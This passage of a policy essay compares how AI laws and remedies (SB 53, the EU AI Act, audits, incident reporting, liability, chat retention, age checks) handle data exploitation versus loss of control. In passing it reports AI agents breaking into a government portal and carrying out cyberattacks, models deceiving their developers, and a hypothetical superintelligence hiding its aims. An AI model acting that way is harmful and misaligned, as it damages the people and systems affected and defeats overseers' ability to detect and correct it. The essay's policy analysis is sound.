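AI companies and their investors spend money on politics. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched in 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules. Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to a group that supports regulation. But any profitable business could supply this money. Nobody has shown an AI company using its users' chats to change how those users vote. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) found that giving an AI personal data about the people it was talking to made it only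 slightly more persuasive.

Australia's Robodebt scheme also provides good evidence about automated decisions. The government compared welfare payments with averaged tax records and wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people. The scheme used simple arithmetic, not advanced AI. Officials ignored years of complaints, but a court challenge forced the government to abandon the method in 2019, and a royal commission later investigated those responsible. Robodebt therefore supports the fourth link but counts against the fifth, because the public did regain control, though too late for many of the victims.

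### What current laws cover

Most laws address only one of the two worries.

| Law | What it does about data use | What it does about loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Very little | Requires safety plans and reports of critical incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Very little | Requires safety plans and incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois's biometric privacy law | Requires consent for faceprints | Nothing |
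| EU AI Act | Bans mass scraping of faces for recognition databases and requires summaries of training data | Requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks |

California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, and its heavier duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must plan for catastrophic risks, meaning events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A company could comply fully with SB 53 and still train on every customer's chats. California covers personal data in a separate privacy law.

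The EU AI Act comes closest to addressing both worries. Its stricter rules for general-purpose models start at 10^25 calculations used in training, a tenth of California's threshold. Its definition of a serious incident also includes violations of laws that protect fundamental rights, and EU law treats data protection as one of those rights.

### Remedies compared

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, covers most of the proposed remedies, including independent verification, incident reporting, liability, whistleblowers and digital rights. But a remedy that looks suited to both worries may help with only one, depending on how legislators write it.

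Independent audits can address both worries if auditors are told to check for both. An auditor told only to test whether a model can build weapons won't check whether the company deletes chats as promised. California has two new laws on the subject. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes SB 813 as creating a framework for organisations that assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405 as creating a registry of auditors who check compliance with state law. AB 1405 could do more to protect data, since state law includes privacy rules.

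Auditors also need independence, whichever worry they address. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. An expert panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom suggested in November that state officials could assign auditors to companies, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

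Incident reporting would also help with both worries, but the Australian Medicare breach shows a gap between existing rules. Privacy laws usually require a report only when a breach involves personal data, and this one apparently didn't. SB 53 covers a loss of control if it causes death or injury, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that substantially raises catastrophic risk. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California officials decided the Hugging Face attack fell below the state's threshold. The Medicare breach was much smaller, so it very probably would have too. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to Australia's parliament that they could choose whether to report such breaches, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

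Governments have begun to close this gap. Australia plans to require reports of misaligned behaviour even when no personal data is involved, and Newsom's panel wants to shorten California's deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the White House has told developers to disclose incidents immediately. However, the practices that federal agencies published in October are voluntary. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that reporting must also cover smaller and freely available models, citing a University of Toronto demonstration in which such models powered a computer worm that adapted as it spread.

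How much whistleblower laws help depends on whom they protect and what those people may reveal. SB 53 protects employees who assess safety risks when they report catastrophic dangers or violations of the law. It offers little protection to the contractors who read people's chats, though they often know how a company treats personal data. Newsom's panel recommends also protecting contractors and former employees. That would help with data exploitation only if the law also protected reports about privacy, including reports of practices that are lawful but hidden from users.

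Liability works well for harms that leave someone able to sue. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over its agents' cyberattacks, and Australia is considering a crime of failing to prevent a model from causing harm. There would be no court after human extinction, so liability must influence companies beforehand. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed adding punitive damages in near misses to reflect the catastrophe a company risked. Suppose an accident caused $1 million of damage but had a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $100 billion. The expected loss from the larger disaster was $100 million, so under his proposal the company could owe far more than the damage it did. But a court would struggle to estimate that probability.

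Strong liability can also discourage companies from reporting incidents. To avoid this, Australia's review recommends exploring legal protection for companies that disclose them promptly, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government would learn about more failures, but companies might escape punishment for some of them. A reasonable compromise would stop regulators from using the report itself as evidence while leaving victims free to sue.

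Limits on data collection directly reduce data exploitation and leave less data for a rogue agent or a future dictator to find. These limits would do little to stop an AI system from pursuing the wrong aims. The Medicare agent, for example, needed no personal data to break into the portal.

Limits on training runs have nearly the opposite effect. Newsom's panel wants the state to be able to restrict the use of AI to design more powerful AI, which could slow progress toward superintelligence. But a company could obey that limit and still use people's chats to choose ads, because targeting doesn't require a more capable model. If companies could no longer gain an advantage by training larger models, they might even want more personal data to improve the ones they had.

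### Keeping chats and scanning them

The two worries conflict most clearly over how long companies keep chats and who looks at them. A company that immediately deletes every conversation prevents them from being leaked, obtained by courts or read by contractors. But it can't find out later that someone had been planning an attack, or that one of its agents had broken into a server.

Companies' retention rules reflect this tension, because a conversation may stay on file even after a user refuses training or deletes it. Under its 2025 rules, Anthropic keeps the chats of users who refuse training for up to 30 days, but if its software flags a chat as violating its usage policy, it can keep the chat for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven. OpenAI usually removes a deleted chat within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal duties.

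Deleting all records after 30 days would have hidden the Medicare breach, because OpenAI discovered it about eight weeks after it happened. But those records came from OpenAI's own tests, not from customers' chats. Governments could require companies to keep test records for a year or more with little loss of privacy, provided the companies removed any personal data that agents had picked up. The conflict is much harder to avoid when customers use agents, since a record of what the agent did may include the customer's emails and bank details.

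Scanning everyone's chats for rare dangers flags many innocent people. Suppose a company scans a billion chats and 1,000 of them contain serious plans for violence. Its software catches 99 per cent of those and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the others. It will flag 990 dangerous chats and about a million harmless ones, so only about one flagged chat in 1,000 will be dangerous. The company might keep the conversations of novelists, nurses and worried parents for longer, or have a stranger read them.

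Failing to act on a warning can be worse. Before the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, OpenAI had flagged and banned the shooter's account but had not told police. The case strongly supports scanning chats with a clear rule on when to call the police. It gives weaker support for keeping everyone's chats, because OpenAI had already found the warning signs. Scanning mainly addresses misuse by people and would do little about a superintelligent system that hid its aims.

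### Age checks and anonymity

Age checks create a similar problem, though the conflict is mostly between protecting privacy and reducing another present harm, the effect of chatbots on children. If OpenAI wrongly estimates that an adult is a teenager, the adult can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document, but that means giving up more personal data to get an ordinary service.

Data collected for age checks can leak. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord announced that hackers may have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents, submitted for such checks, from an outside supplier. California has chosen a less intrusive method for 2027, in which a phone or computer sends apps only the user's age group. Parents or users enter the age themselves, so a determined teenager can lie. A stricter check would stop more teenagers, but it would also make it harder for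 adults to ask anonymously about abuse or an illness.

### Secrecy about dangerous models

Openness helps people discover how a company uses data, but publishing everything about a dangerous model could help someone misuse it. SB 53 lets companies remove material from the safety documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain what type of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years, but they could still hide some embarrassing facts along with dangerous ones.

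Companies already reveal very little. Manifold Security examined 59 agent incidents, and only 12 per cent of the disclosures identified the exact model and version, according to IT Brew. Governments can be secretive too. Australia released the recommendations of its Medicare review but not the findings, so outsiders can't judge whether the recommendations address what went wrong.

Much of this conflict is about when to disclose information and to whom. In August, OpenAI could have told Services Australia about the hole in the agency's portal without telling the public how to exploit it, then published the details after the repair. Information about training data and chat retention rarely needs the same secrecy, since knowing how long a company keeps messages doesn't help anyone build a weapon.

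Freely downloadable models can reduce data exploitation, but they make dangerous AI harder to control. Someone who runs a model on her own computer can ask about her health without any company keeping a record, which protects her better than any privacy policy. But the developer can't monitor what people do with the copies or recall them if the model proves dangerous. Regulators could allow free release of models that pass tests for dangerous abilities and restrict the rest, though people who wanted the most capable models would still have to trust a company with their chats.
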